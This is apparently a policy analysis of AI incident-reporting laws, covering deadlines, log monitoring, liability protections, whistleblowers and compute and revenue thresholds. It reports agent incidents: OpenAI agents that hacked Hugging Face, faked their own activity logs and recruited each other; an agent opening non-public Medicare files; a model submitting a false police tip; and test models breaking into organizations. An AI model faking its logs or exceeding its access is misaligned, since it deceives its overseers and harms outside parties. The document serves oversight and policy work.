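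ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the EU Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's text, they have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Setting a shorter deadline for stolen weights than for a death makes some sense if the aim is to let others act, since a warning can limit what a thief does with the weights. However, a model that has contributed to one death may contribute to another.

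Under the Code, a company's deadline is counted only from when it knows that its own model was involved. Hugging Face detected the July attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI's deadline would have been counted from the later date.

The White House's October demand is vaguer than any of these rules. Curi and colleagues quote its warning that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated, but the statement doesn't specify when a delay begins.

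### Two slow notices

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false homicide tip through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. In the second case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in Australia's Medicare system on June 18. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

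| Moment | Philadelphia tip | Medicare files |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 18 | June 18 |
| Detection | September 28, 72 days later | August, 44 to 74 days later |
| Judgement | Not public | Not public |
| Notice | October 7, 9 days after detection | September 10, 10 to 40 days after detection |
| Total delay | 81 days | 84 days |

Neither event is likely to have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, and New York's law had not taken effect, but the deadlines are still useful for comparison. In Philadelphia, a 72-hour deadline counted from detection would have fallen on October 1, and the police would have heard six days sooner. Moran's seven-day deadline would have meant they heard two days sooner. Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit with six days to spare, even though the police had heard nothing for 81 days.

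OpenAI did worse by the same measure. It would have missed both the 72-hour and the seven-day deadlines no matter which day in August it learned of the Medicare breach, and California's deadline too if it learned before August 26.

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay was in detection. Even if the law had required Anthropic to notify the police within an hour of discovery, they would still have waited 72 days.

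### Duties to look and to keep records

Anthropic found most of its October cases in a review of transcripts that began in July, according to its account, quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The review started with cybersecurity tests, in which the models weren't supposed to have internet access, and then moved to tests in which they browsed real websites. This order was reasonable because the cybersecurity incidents were more serious, but it meant that a false police tip could go unnoticed while staff reviewed other transcripts.

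Monitoring for broken rules might not have caught the tip either. The model was generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Monitoring also needs to cover effects on outsiders. After the discovery, Anthropic added a validation step to future tests and restricted some of its models' internet access.

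How often a developer checks for incidents can matter much more than the reporting deadline. Suppose a developer reviews its agents' logs every 90 days and finds every incident. An incident then goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. If the developer uses all of a 15-day deadline, the authorities hear about the incident after an average of 60 days. Cutting the deadline to three days reduces that average to 48 days. Reviewing the logs every week while keeping the 15-day deadline reduces it to 18.5 days.

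The same imbalance appeared at Anthropic, where contractors used a flaw in the company's contractor platforms to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. This access remained possible for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, The Next Web reports. The response was so fast that a reporting deadline could have improved it little, though better monitoring could have alerted the company sooner.

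A monitoring duty can't require staff to read everything that millions of agents do. Developers can have other models read the logs, but those models will miss some incidents and raise false alarms. Customers may also object to the developer reading their conversations. The developer's own tests are the best place to start, since they raise no customer privacy concerns and the developer can control every internet connection. Legislators could require developers to record all outgoing connections from test systems and to review unexpected ones within a few days.

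Members of Congress have had trouble finding out whether companies already do this. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked Anthropic whether anyone had kept network logs of the tests in which its models broke into three organizations, and who was responsible for reading the logs. They had asked in August whether anyone noticed unusual activity before July 23, but Anthropic's reply did not address the question. The earliest break-in dates to April, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at the end of July.

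According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission warns that evidence is often scattered and may already be overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. The Commission therefore considers it essential for companies to track relevant information before anything goes wrong.

An agent can also tamper with the record. OpenAI's agents, for example, faked parts of their own activity logs. The US agencies' key practices call for tamper-resistant logs, according to Hoefer. In practice, this means storing logs where the agent can't write or delete anything. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, which would help victims find out whom to call.

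### A short notice first, details later

Three days is rarely enough time to work out why an agent misbehaved, so staged reporting requires a short notice first and a fuller account later. In the first notice, the company can state what happened, whether it is still happening, who may be affected and what it doesn't yet know. It can explain the cause and the permanent fix in the later report.

Under the EU Code, companies update their report every four weeks until an incident is resolved and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the same intervals. Moran's bill would require supplemental reports whenever important new information emerges. Under California's law, a developer "may file an amended report" but does not have to.

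That difference could have mattered after the Hugging Face hack. Suppose OpenAI had reported the hack to California in July. Evidence that the agents had faked their logs, which bears directly on whether they used deception, became public in late August. The law would not have required OpenAI to add this evidence to its report, so officials could have kept relying on an outdated account.

Early reports will contain mistakes. If a company fears that officials will treat a correction as proof of a false statement, it will leave out anything it isn't sure of, and officials will learn little from the notice. Moran's bill directs the Commerce Secretary to design the rules for cases in which the facts are incomplete. Regulators should go further and state that they won't penalize an honest mistake that the company promptly corrects. This protection shouldn't cover a company that learns its first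 notice was wrong and doesn't correct it.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Every deadline in the table depends on what the developer knows or has reason to believe. A company that never looks for problems may therefore never have to file a report. It also avoids creating evidence that others could use against it.

Suppose a review of old transcripts costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of uncovering a serious incident. Finding the incident early would save the company $10 million in later damage, but reporting it would add $8 million in legal costs. The expected gain is 30% of the $2 million difference, or $600,000, so the company would expect to lose money on the review. If the law reduced the added legal costs to $3 million, the expected gain would rise to $2.1 million, which is more than the review costs.

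A company that discloses an incident may have to pay to defend itself in court, even if it expects to win. The Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack after the company had disclosed its role, and California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over its testing practices. OpenAI called the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit".

Safety assessments raise a similar problem. California requires large developers to submit summaries of "any assessments" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Read literally, this requirement leaves a developer that made no assessment with nothing to submit. Developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, which partly offsets the problem, but they still decide how often and how thoroughly to assess those risks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER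 Act* (2026) is better worded because it would require a summary of "an assessment" every three months or on another agreed schedule, which implies that the developer has to carry one out.

Legislators can require companies to look for problems, reduce the legal risk of finding them, or do both. A duty to look preserves everyone's right to sue. But it is much easier for a regulator to check that a company ran a review than to check that its staff tried hard, so there is a case for some legal protection as well.

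### Keeping reports out of court

Moran's bill would strongly protect developers that submit reports. Nobody could use a report, or material the developer created solely to prepare it, as evidence against that developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

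Exceptions would let agencies use a report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty. The developer also remains liable for the underlying conduct if someone can prove it with information obtained independently of the report.

If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue using its own server logs. It could probably also demand the developer's original activity logs, because the developer didn't create them solely for the report. But it couldn't use the explanation the developer wrote for the Commerce Department, even though that might be the clearest account of what went wrong.

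The words "sole purpose" could discourage engineers from writing the candid incident analysis they need to fix their systems. An analysis used for both the repair and the report would fall outside the protection, so a cautious lawyer might tell them to write as little as possible for internal use. It would be better to protect a single root-cause analysis that the company uses for both purposes, as long as the original records stay available to the other side.

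The bill also doesn't specify whether evidence is independent of a report if the report led officials to it. Officials who have read a report know which records to ask for and which employees to question. Prosecutors will argue that evidence found this way is independent, and developers will dispute that.

The bill also exempts reports from public-records laws, so victims may not learn that an agent was in their systems. Without that knowledge, a victim has no reason to search its logs, and its right to sue on independent evidence is of little use. Any protection for reports to the government should therefore depend on the developer also notifying the people its agent harmed.

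The strongest objection to immunity is that it protects negligent companies. A company could run reckless tests, report the damage on time and leave its victims with a weaker case. Moran's bill partly addresses this by preserving liability, but some kinds of negligence are hard to prove without a company's own account of what its engineers knew.

Narrower protection is possible. GovAI recommends piloting safe-harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody yet knows how AI developers would respond. It could cover only reports that arrive on time, exclude deliberate violations and concealment, and end if the number and quality of reports don't improve. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also supports liability safe harbours. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they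 take part in good faith.

The EU offers less protection. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is not certain that this principle will hold in practice. The principle also doesn't prevent anyone from using the facts in the report.

### The evidence from aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation is the usual model for protected reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that people who promptly and voluntarily report near misses are almost never disciplined. It credits this approach with helping make commercial flying extremely safe.

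The main US aviation safety reporting programme gives only limited immunity. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator then waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations don't qualify.

This is good evidence that people will report mistakes to a trusted body that doesn't punish them, but weaker evidence for Moran's bill. Aviation's safety record also comes from better aircraft, training and traffic control, so nobody can attribute it to immunity alone. The programme protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas AI developers are companies worried about lawsuits. Anonymity is also hard to preserve among so few developers.

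Cybersecurity provides a closer precedent, because Congress's 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure includes a similar bar on using reports as evidence. But the law's existence doesn't show that such a bar makes companies more candid. The best test would compare what companies report before and after they receive protection, and check those reports against incidents that victims or outside researchers discover.

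### Penalties for late or missing reports

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers would lose 0.2% of a year's revenue. If it thought regulators had a one in ten chance of discovering a violation, the expected fine would be $100,000, far less than a damaging disclosure might cost.

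The federal bills would allow a separate fine for each day a violation continues, up to $2 million a day under Moran's bill and $1 million under the FRONTIER Act. A report 30 days late could therefore cost a company up to $60 million or $30 million, respectively. Daily fines give a company a reason to report even after it has missed the deadline.

But they can also discourage a late confession. Suppose a new manager finds that a colleague recognized a reportable incident six months ago and told nobody. Under Moran's bill, the company might already owe up to $360 million, so it might be tempted to stay silent. The bill requires the Secretary to consider good-faith efforts to comply, but only as one factor among several. A published discount for companies that come forward before anyone else finds out would give them a stronger reason to report.

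Larger fines also do little if nobody outside the company learns that it missed a deadline, and its employees are the people most likely to know.

### Employees who report

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

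The definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the test network might be the first to notice strange traffic, but may not qualify. The definition doesn't mention contractors, although developers rely on them heavily for testing. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of law. An agent's escape might not involve any violation if it doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

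The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls odd because the act's incident channel would accept reports from members of the public, including employees. The earlier discussion draft had broad protections that covered the whole industry and that employees could not sign away. Moran's bill also has no whistleblower protections.

Developers can reasonably worry that a mistaken or disgruntled employee will expose trade secrets. Sending protected reports to a government office that must keep them confidential addresses most of this concern. The protection should cover anyone who works on the models, including contractors, and should require only a reasonable belief that something is wrong. An engineer who has seen unexplained traffic shouldn't have to prove catastrophic risk before reporting it.

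Such reports would also help regulators enforce deadlines. Regulators can usually establish when an event happened and when notice arrived, but the dates in between depend on what people inside the company knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that there is "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". An employee who saw the warning signs could help answer that question.

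### Who investigates

Without the work METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face hack, the public might not know that the agents faked their logs or how they recruited each other. OpenAI didn't have to give them access, and the narrow scope of their work probably helped them publish within six weeks of the attack.

The investigators could reconstruct the event in detail, but OpenAI's limits on the review kept them from answering the questions that matter most for a reporting rule: whether the company should have detected the event sooner and how it decided what to report. The period under review began on June 26, at least 26 days after OpenAI had noticed irregular activity, and the company did not let the investigators examine its safeguards or response.

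An agent opened the Medicare files on June 18, eight days before the period began. Nothing public shows that the two incidents had the same cause, but an investigator free to examine earlier events might have looked for a connection.

GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It also wants developers to prepare plans to fix the failures, and regulators to check that developers follow those plans. Limiting the requirement to serious cases is sensible because few people have the skills to investigate, and an investigation takes engineers away from repairs.

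Neither federal bill fully provides for this. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Secretary subpoena witnesses, demand records and order corrective action, but only to enforce its reporting duty. An official could use those powers to check whether a company reported on time, but would find it harder to justify using them to investigate why the company's AI agents escaped.

The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verification organizations access to the largest developers' unredacted records. These organizations would have to disclose any material limits on their access, as METR and Redwood did voluntarily. They would report at least every six months, but they would assess a company's overall risk management rather than investigate particular incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for giving the government no power to subpoena witnesses or demand documents when it receives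 an incident report.

The commentary prefers the model of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. US law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of civil suits for damages, so investigators can write frankly about causes. Victims don't lose their evidence, because the parties can still use the underlying facts. Protecting conclusions but not facts would suit AI incidents better than a rule that also restricts what regulators may do with a report.

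An investigative body also needs a firm legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 and modeled on the NTSB, produced a respected report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. But it had no subpoena power and existed under an executive order rather than a statute. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board with a memo while it was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a major breach of telephone companies.

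## Scaling the duties to the size of the firm

Part of the cost of keeping logs, reviewing them and writing reports is nearly the same for a firm of 50 people as for one of 5,000. Both need somebody who understands the law, a way to test for dangerous capabilities and a plan for handling an incident. Other costs grow with the business. For example, a company that runs more agents has more logs to read.

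Suppose a firm with revenue *R* has fixed compliance costs *F*, and its other compliance costs take a constant share *v* of revenue. Compliance then takes up this share of its revenue:

*F*/*R* + *v*

The first term shrinks as the firm grows. If *F* is $2 million and *v* is 0.1%, a lab with $80 million in revenue spends 2.6% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion spends 0.11%. These amounts are invented, but any rule with large fixed costs has the same effect.

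There are few official estimates of the compliance burden. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, it estimated that the paperwork would take all the affected companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. If ten companies shared that equally, each would need about a quarter of one employee's time. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system, but it was considering products such as hiring software, and the EU added the duties for general-purpose models later. Neither estimate includes testing a frontier model or monitoring its agents, which probably costs much more than the paperwork.

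Companies have described those costs only in general terms. OpenAI said that tighter security during training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, thinks the safeguards may be necessary, but he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter California rules OpenAI wants could become a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones. OpenAI made a similar argument a year earlier, when it was lobbying for fewer state rules, writing to Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot".

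Training a frontier model is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. Fixed compliance costs of $2 million would add less than 2% to that. The 10^26 threshold therefore already excludes most of the small businesses people worry about. The difficult cases are labs with a lot of investors' money and little income.

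### The possible yardsticks

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists several ways to decide which models a law should cover, including capability test scores, revenue, number of users and training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model). Some bills also count research spending. SB 53 provides useful criteria for comparing these measures. According to AGORA's copy of the law, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions each year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how complicated the coverage test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

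| Yardstick | What it indicates | Can the developer know it before training? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly how capable the model may be | Yes, approximately | With difficulty, since many developers keep it secret |
| Revenue | How easily the firm can pay for compliance | Usually | Yes, if the firm publishes accounts |
| Research spending | The scale of the effort | Yes, from its budget | Only with access to its accounts |
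| Number of users | How many people a failure could reach | No | Partly |
| Capability, as judged by an agency | How dangerous the model is | No | Yes, if the agency can test it |

California's definition counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, including revenue unrelated to AI. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts spending on security and evaluation as well as on training, so a lab that spends more on safety moves closer to the bill's heavier duties. The effect is probably small, because training costs so much more, but the bill could easily leave safety spending out.

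### Working out the compute

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, or six per parameter per token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, compute the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters that a lab trains on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

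This is just under the 10^26 threshold. But California and New York also count any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies later. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour whatever worked. If this later training adds 10%, the total becomes 1.056 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. Any increase above about 4.2% would put it over the threshold.

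The statute doesn't specify which operations count as reinforcement learning. The model first generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer then trains on them, at about six. Suppose the lab uses 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts. The total is 9.96 × 10^25 operations if only the training counts, which is under the threshold, and 1.008 × 10^26 if generation also counts, which is over it. The second reading fits the law better, since the attempts are part of the process and have no other use. The formula also leaves out some operations, which could easily exceed 4%, so a lab this close to the threshold should use its machines' own records.

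A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model on which it intends to use this much computing power. A lab that plans its reinforcement learning from the start therefore can't delay becoming a frontier developer by doing that stage last.

### How the rules combine the yardsticks

California and New York use compute to decide which developers their laws cover and revenue to decide which duties each developer has. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also provide a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. In New York, they must also make assessment payments to the state, according to the National Law Review. New York exempts qualifying academic research at its accredited colleges and universities.

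The penalties depend more on a firm's size than the duties do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, describes civil penalties only for large frontier developers. The National Law Review also describes New York's penalties, of up to $3 million, as applying only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but these penalties don't apply if they fail to do so.

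The EU relies on compute but sets a lower threshold and allows more discretion. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the provider then owes the heavier duties whatever its revenue. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its test scores or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that may pose systemic risk despite falling below the numerical thresholds. The Act calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply, and the Code of Practice lets such firms ask the AI Office for help.

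Anthropic (2026) set out its own thresholds in June in the *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research and development spending above $1 billion. An agency would review these criteria at least annually, and Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Baker Botts describes Anthropic's draft federal bill as putting the framework's ideas into law.

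Under the draft, covered developers would hire outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, and could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft's coverage is also weaker than SB 53's, because it places no duties on a developer that meets neither financial test.

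The FRONTIER Act has several tiers above a compute threshold of 10^26, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the large tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, and the very large tier covers those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *HR9925*, says that the amounts for the large tier cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates, and that large developers would need annual independent audits.

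Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a US House bill, has no revenue threshold. It gives the Commerce Secretary 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model can do things the bill makes reportable. A company that modifies someone else's model is also covered if its changes take the model over a threshold.

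### Four invented firms

The first firm is a start-up with 20 employees. It adapts an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses only 10^22 operations of its own.

The independent lab has trained its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earns $80 million a year, all from AI. It has spent $900 million on AI over three years and never more than $400 million in one year.

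The supermarket's lab is identical, except that it belongs to a supermarket group with $30 billion in revenue and no other AI business.

The research lab has 200 employees, no revenue and no affiliates. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations but hasn't released it.

| Rules | Start-up | Independent lab | Supermarket's lab | Research lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
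| California and New York | None of these duties | Basic duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| EU | Probably none | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties once it offers the model in the EU |
| Anthropic's framework | None | None | None | Full duties |
| FRONTIER Act | At most the lightest duties | Lowest frontier tier | Lowest frontier tier | Lowest frontier tier |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Only if its changes take the model over a threshold | Depends on the Secretary's thresholds | Depends on the Secretary's thresholds | Depends on the Secretary's thresholds |

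The start-up falls outside California's law because it isn't a frontier developer. Its adapted model probably counts as a frontier model, since the computing used to train the original counts toward the threshold. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing, and the start-up has used one part in 20,000. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did.

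The supermarket's lab has much heavier duties than the independent lab in California, although their models are equally dangerous. This is reasonable because the supermarket group can afford to comply, and because counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. However, companies count as affiliates only through control, so a large technology company could supply most of a lab's money without changing the lab's status.

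Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, so the supermarket's sales make no difference. This addresses one concern of the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, who warned that company-wide thresholds could cover huge firms in other industries that are merely exploring AI. But the framework also exempts the lab completely, even though its model used 20 times the framework's computing threshold.

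The research lab spends more than ten times what a frontier training run costs, but California and New York treat it as a smaller developer because it sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act would too, because its large tier requires revenue as well as spending. In the EU, the lab might count as a small or medium-sized firm, since it has fewer than 250 employees and no turnover. Only Anthropic's framework would give it the full duties. A state could fix this by keeping the basic duties for every frontier developer and applying the fuller ones to any that passed either a revenue or a spending test.

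### How California's revenue line rose

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, whatever the developer's revenue. SB 53 used a revenue threshold instead. An earlier version set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million, and amendments in September 2025 raised it to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Others removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

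A lab with $300 million in revenue would have counted as large under the earlier $100 million threshold, but under the final $500 million threshold it needs no safety framework and faces none of the civil penalties. For a fast-growing company, the change mostly postpones the duties. If a lab's revenue triples every year, it takes about 18 months to grow from $100 million to $500 million. The law also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a lab that passes $500 million in March 2027 isn't a large developer until January 2028. It could release a much more capable model in the meantime.

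The concession didn't satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. They objected to the bill's focus on large developers, arguing that small ones can build equally risky models. They had a point, but their letter wrongly described the amended bill as covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The amendments left basic duties in place for every frontier developer.

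Revenue thresholds rose in some other proposals and fell in others. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have covered companies with $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, so its revenue threshold also rose fivefold within a year. The June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act used $500 million, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Seven weeks later, the bill required both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. It would therefore cover a lab with $60 million in revenue that spent over $1 billion on AI, but not one with $600 million in revenue that spent $900 million.

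California will soon have a chance to reconsider its definitions, because the Department of Technology's first recommendations on them are due by January 1, 2027. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote treats which companies to cover as an open question.

### Dangerous models below the thresholds

The most serious objection to any revenue threshold is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its developer's revenue. Newsom's experts made this argument, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had made a similar argument about compute in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the largest ones.

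Revenue is still a reasonable guide to how much paperwork a firm can afford, but a poor guide to whether the government should hear about a stolen model or an agent that has hurt someone. California and New York mostly respect this distinction, since their duty to report incidents doesn't depend on revenue. Anthropic's framework does not respect it, and its duty to report would apply to fewer companies. Its definition of theft is better than SB 53's, though, because copying a model's weights without permission would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

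Compute thresholds have a different weakness in that they miss capable models trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. *N* is the number of parameters in use, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Assembly committee's analysis names R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as an example of a frontier model, although R1 almost certainly doesn't meet the bill's own definition.

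The gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given skill falls by two-thirds every year, a skill that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years, and no compute threshold now in use would cover it. Distillation can shorten that time further. *Beyond FLOPs* gives similar reasons for doubting that definitions based on compute will last.

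A compute threshold can still give early warning of new dangers, because the most capable models tend to come from the developers that use the most computing. By the time a model trained with less computing gains a dangerous skill, the government should already know about that skill from the developer whose model had it first. But this doesn't work for a specialized biology model that no frontier developer has matched, and it doesn't help anyone find out when a model trained with less computing has caused harm.

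Some of that harm may come from agents built on models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They argue that the rules should take into account an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, and that reporting should extend to the companies that deploy models. The original developer of an open model usually can't see what it does on other people's machines.

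Capability thresholds such as those in Moran's bill address the danger directly, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the bill covers it. A small developer might have to pay for expert biological and cyber tests just to learn that it has no duties under the bill. An agency could run the tests itself, but there are far too many models to test them all. The EU's approach is more practical. It presumes that models above a compute threshold are covered and lets officials add a smaller one when they have evidence that it is dangerous. SB 53 gives no official that power. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but the September amendments replaced this with recommendations to the legislature.

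### Staying under the line

Any sharp threshold gives firms a reason to stay just below it, but the incentive is weak when the threshold is based on revenue. If crossing $500 million adds $3 million a year in costs, a company expecting $501 million might delay a contract until January, but one expecting $600 million wouldn't turn away $100 million in sales. A developer also has little reason to skip the last stage of training, which often makes a model much more useful to customers.

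Firms are more likely to change how they count operations and spending. A lab could leave out the operations its model used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, or claim that some of its spending wasn't for AI. The FRONTIER Act guards against one version of this by counting AI spending regardless of how the company accounts for it.

California's definition of a frontier developer has a more serious gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which applies 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total exceeds 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither has used that much computing. The law counts affiliates' revenue but doesn't clearly count their computing, so two subsidiaries of one group could try the same arrangement. A court might refuse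 to accept a split whose only purpose was to avoid the law. The legislature could remove the doubt by requiring affiliates, and companies that agree to train a model jointly, to count their computing together.

Increasing duties gradually would also weaken the incentive to stay below the revenue line. For example, a company that crosses the line could have six months to publish its first framework. Averaging revenue over several years is less suitable, because a young lab's average can remain low long after the lab has become large.

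### Lighter versions of the duties

Legislators can make the duties easier to meet instead of exempting small firms. Shorter forms would help least with incident reports, since California's form already has only four items, and more with safety frameworks. A regulator could publish a template for a small lab to state which dangers it tests for, what result would stop a release and who makes the decision. A lab with one model could complete it in a few pages. Small labs might all copy the same answers, so the regulator should ask for each lab's own thresholds and test results.

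Letting several authorities accept one report would help firms of every size. An incident involving a model in use worldwide could require reports to California, New York and the EU, each with its own form and deadline. If each report took 40 hours, three would take 120, while a single report that met all three sets of requirements might take 60. California's option to accept equivalent federal standards is a step in this direction, and Moran's bill would direct the Secretary to minimize duplication and undue burden. Governments might agree on the weakest version of a common report, but they can avoid this by including every question any of them asks and letting each authority ask for more afterwards.

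Longer deadlines suit some duties much better than others. Giving a small lab three more months to write a framework does the public little harm, but giving it another month to report stolen weights defeats the purpose of the report. It is better to keep the deadline for a short first notice and give the lab more time for the full account. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. That would be reasonable for a missing contact address, but not for an incident that a company concealed.

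Regulators can also help small labs comply. A small lab may have nobody who can judge whether an event is reportable, and a telephone line staffed by specialists would cost much less than having every lab hire a lawyer. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting, which could include software that turns an agent's logs into a draft report. The Assembly committee describes CalCompute, the public computing cluster envisaged in SB 53, as supporting safety testing as well as research. If the state pays to build it, small labs could use it to run tests they couldn't otherwise afford. Officials who advise a company would have a conflict of interest if they later decided whether to penalize it, so a regulator should keep the two jobs separate.

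The best candidate for a universal duty is a narrow requirement to report the theft of unreleased weights and any serious incident, such as an injury or an agent's break-in at another organization. It would apply to any company that trains, modifies or runs a general-purpose model. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models but doesn't require it. If a small firm has a 5% chance of a reportable event each year, and investigating and reporting one costs $100,000, the expected cost is $5,000 a year, though most firms would pay nothing in a typical year.

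To keep the burden low, the duty should begin only when the company actually knows of the event, and it shouldn't require a small firm to monitor its agents as closely as OpenAI or Anthropic do. This would let some incidents go unnoticed. The start-up with 20 employees, for example, might learn that its agent had broken into a hospital only when the hospital called. It would then have to send the authorities a short notice, which the current state laws don't require of it. Without that notice, the company that trained the original model might never hear about the break-in.
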